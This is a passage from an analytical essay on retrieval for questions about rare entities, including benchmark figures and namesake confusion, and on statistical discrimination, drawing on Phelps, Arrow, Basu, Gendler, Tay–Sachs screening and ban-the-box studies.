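| None | 22.7 | 36.4 | 50.3 |
| BM25 | 30.5 | 31.8 | 42.6 |
| Contriever | 29.7 | 41.5 | 52.7 |
| RPDR | 41.4 | 42.9 | 52.1 |

All three methods helped with rare entities, but BM25 made answers about other entities worse, apparently because the passages it retrieved misled the model on questions it could answer correctly without them. Using BM25 only for rare entities would have been better than using it always or never.

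A model can also answer incorrectly even when the retrieved passages contain the answer. For 62.6% of the questions about rare entities, the right answer appeared in BM25's top ten passages, yet GPT-3.5 answered only 30.5% correctly. Xion and colleagues also found that retrieving more documents did not alone improve accuracy, although models did well when given exactly the right information. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and current models are probably much better at ignoring irrelevant passages.

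Similar names are likely to remain a problem for retrieval. For a question about where John XIX, a pope from Rome, was born, Contriever returned a passage about John X of Antioch, a Greek Orthodox patriarch from Latakia in Syria. A model that relies on this passage will answer "Latakia", and may cite a real source for it. If the model's only information about John XIX is that he was a medieval pope, guessing "Rome" from the category would have been safer.

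Yona and colleagues argue that a model should use its own uncertainty to decide when to search, since current systems often look up facts the model could already recall. For category guesses, this rule could lead to too few searches. A model with 80% confidence in "Italy" might not search, even though it has no direct evidence about the individual and a search could find the exceptions. The decision to search should depend on both the model's confidence in the answer and how much information it has about the individual.

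Some facts are not online, such as the birthdays of most people who aren't public figures. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search fails, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing.

### Judging people by their group

When the subject is a person, guessing from the category can also be unfair. Economists call one form of this statistical discrimination. In *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972), Edmund Phelps described an employer who can't observe an applicant's ability directly, but has a noisy test score and knows the average ability of the applicant's group. The most accurate estimate comes from the river formula, which here moves the score toward the group average. If w is 0.5 and two groups average 70 and 60, an applicant from each group who scores 80 gets an estimate of 75 or 70 respectively, even if the employer dislikes neither group.

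It can happen even when the averages are equal. Suppose both groups average 60, but the test is less reliable for one group, so that w is 0.4 instead of 0.8. An applicant from that group who scores 80 then gets an estimate of 68 instead of 76. Strong applicants from that group lose out because the employer has worse evidence about them, much as unusual people do when a model's training data contains little about them.

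Kenneth Arrow added in *The Theory of Discrimination* (1973) that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling. If employers expect less of a group and reward its members less for acquiring skills, fewer of them will have a reason to acquire any. The employers' belief about the group average is then accurate, but partly because they acted on it. Zou and Liu raise a related concern that priors from language models can carry over historical discrimination from the training text. Their safeguards compare the prior with the data, so they will not detect bias if both are biased in the same direction.

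Some philosophers hold that judging a person by their group can be wrong even if the judgement is accurate. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Rima Basu considers somebody who expects a black diner to tip badly because of statistics about tipping. She argues that this belief can wrong the diner even if the evidence supports it and he does tip badly. One version of this view, called moral encroachment, says that a belief that could wrong somebody needs more evidence than a harmless one, so t in the decision rule should be higher for such beliefs. Critics such as Georgi Gardiner reply that moral stakes can't change how well the evidence supports a belief, and that the people in these examples have often just reasoned badly. The debate is relevant to language models even if they have no beliefs, because people form beliefs from their answers.

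Tamar Gendler's *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011) describes a dinner that the black historian John Hope Franklin hosted in 1995 at his club in Washington, where few members were black but many of the staff were. A white woman gave him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. By Franklin's account, all the attendants wore uniforms and he did not. So the woman had direct evidence that he was a guest or a member, but gave it less weight than the colour of his skin. We can criticise this over-shrinkage without deciding whether accurate beliefs can wrong people.

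Gendler also argues that refusing to use information about groups makes judgments less accurate, which can harm other people. Tay–Sachs disease, which usually kills children by the age of about five, used to be far more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. From the 1970s, doctors offered carrier tests to people with that ancestry. Michael Kaback, who started the first large programme, reported that affected births among Jews in North America fell by more than 90%. Doctors who refused to consider ancestry would have missed many of the families at risk.

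Base rates can also protect people from suspicion. Suppose a background check finds a conviction under an applicant's name, and 20 people in the area share that name. Without further details, there is about a 5% chance that the record is his. An employer who ignores how common the name is will treat him as a criminal.

The Tay–Sachs programme used ancestry to decide whom to test, then relied on each person's result. This is much easier to defend than drawing a conclusion from ancestry alone. A language model could similarly use an entity's category to decide where to search and which namesakes to rule out.

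Withholding direct evidence can make people rely on the group more. Many American states and cities have "ban the box" laws, which bar employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. Among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants got 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants before the laws and 43% more afterwards. Employers that could no longer ask had apparently started guessing from race who had a record. The question had done harm too, since employers that asked it were 63% more likely to call applicants without a record than those with one.
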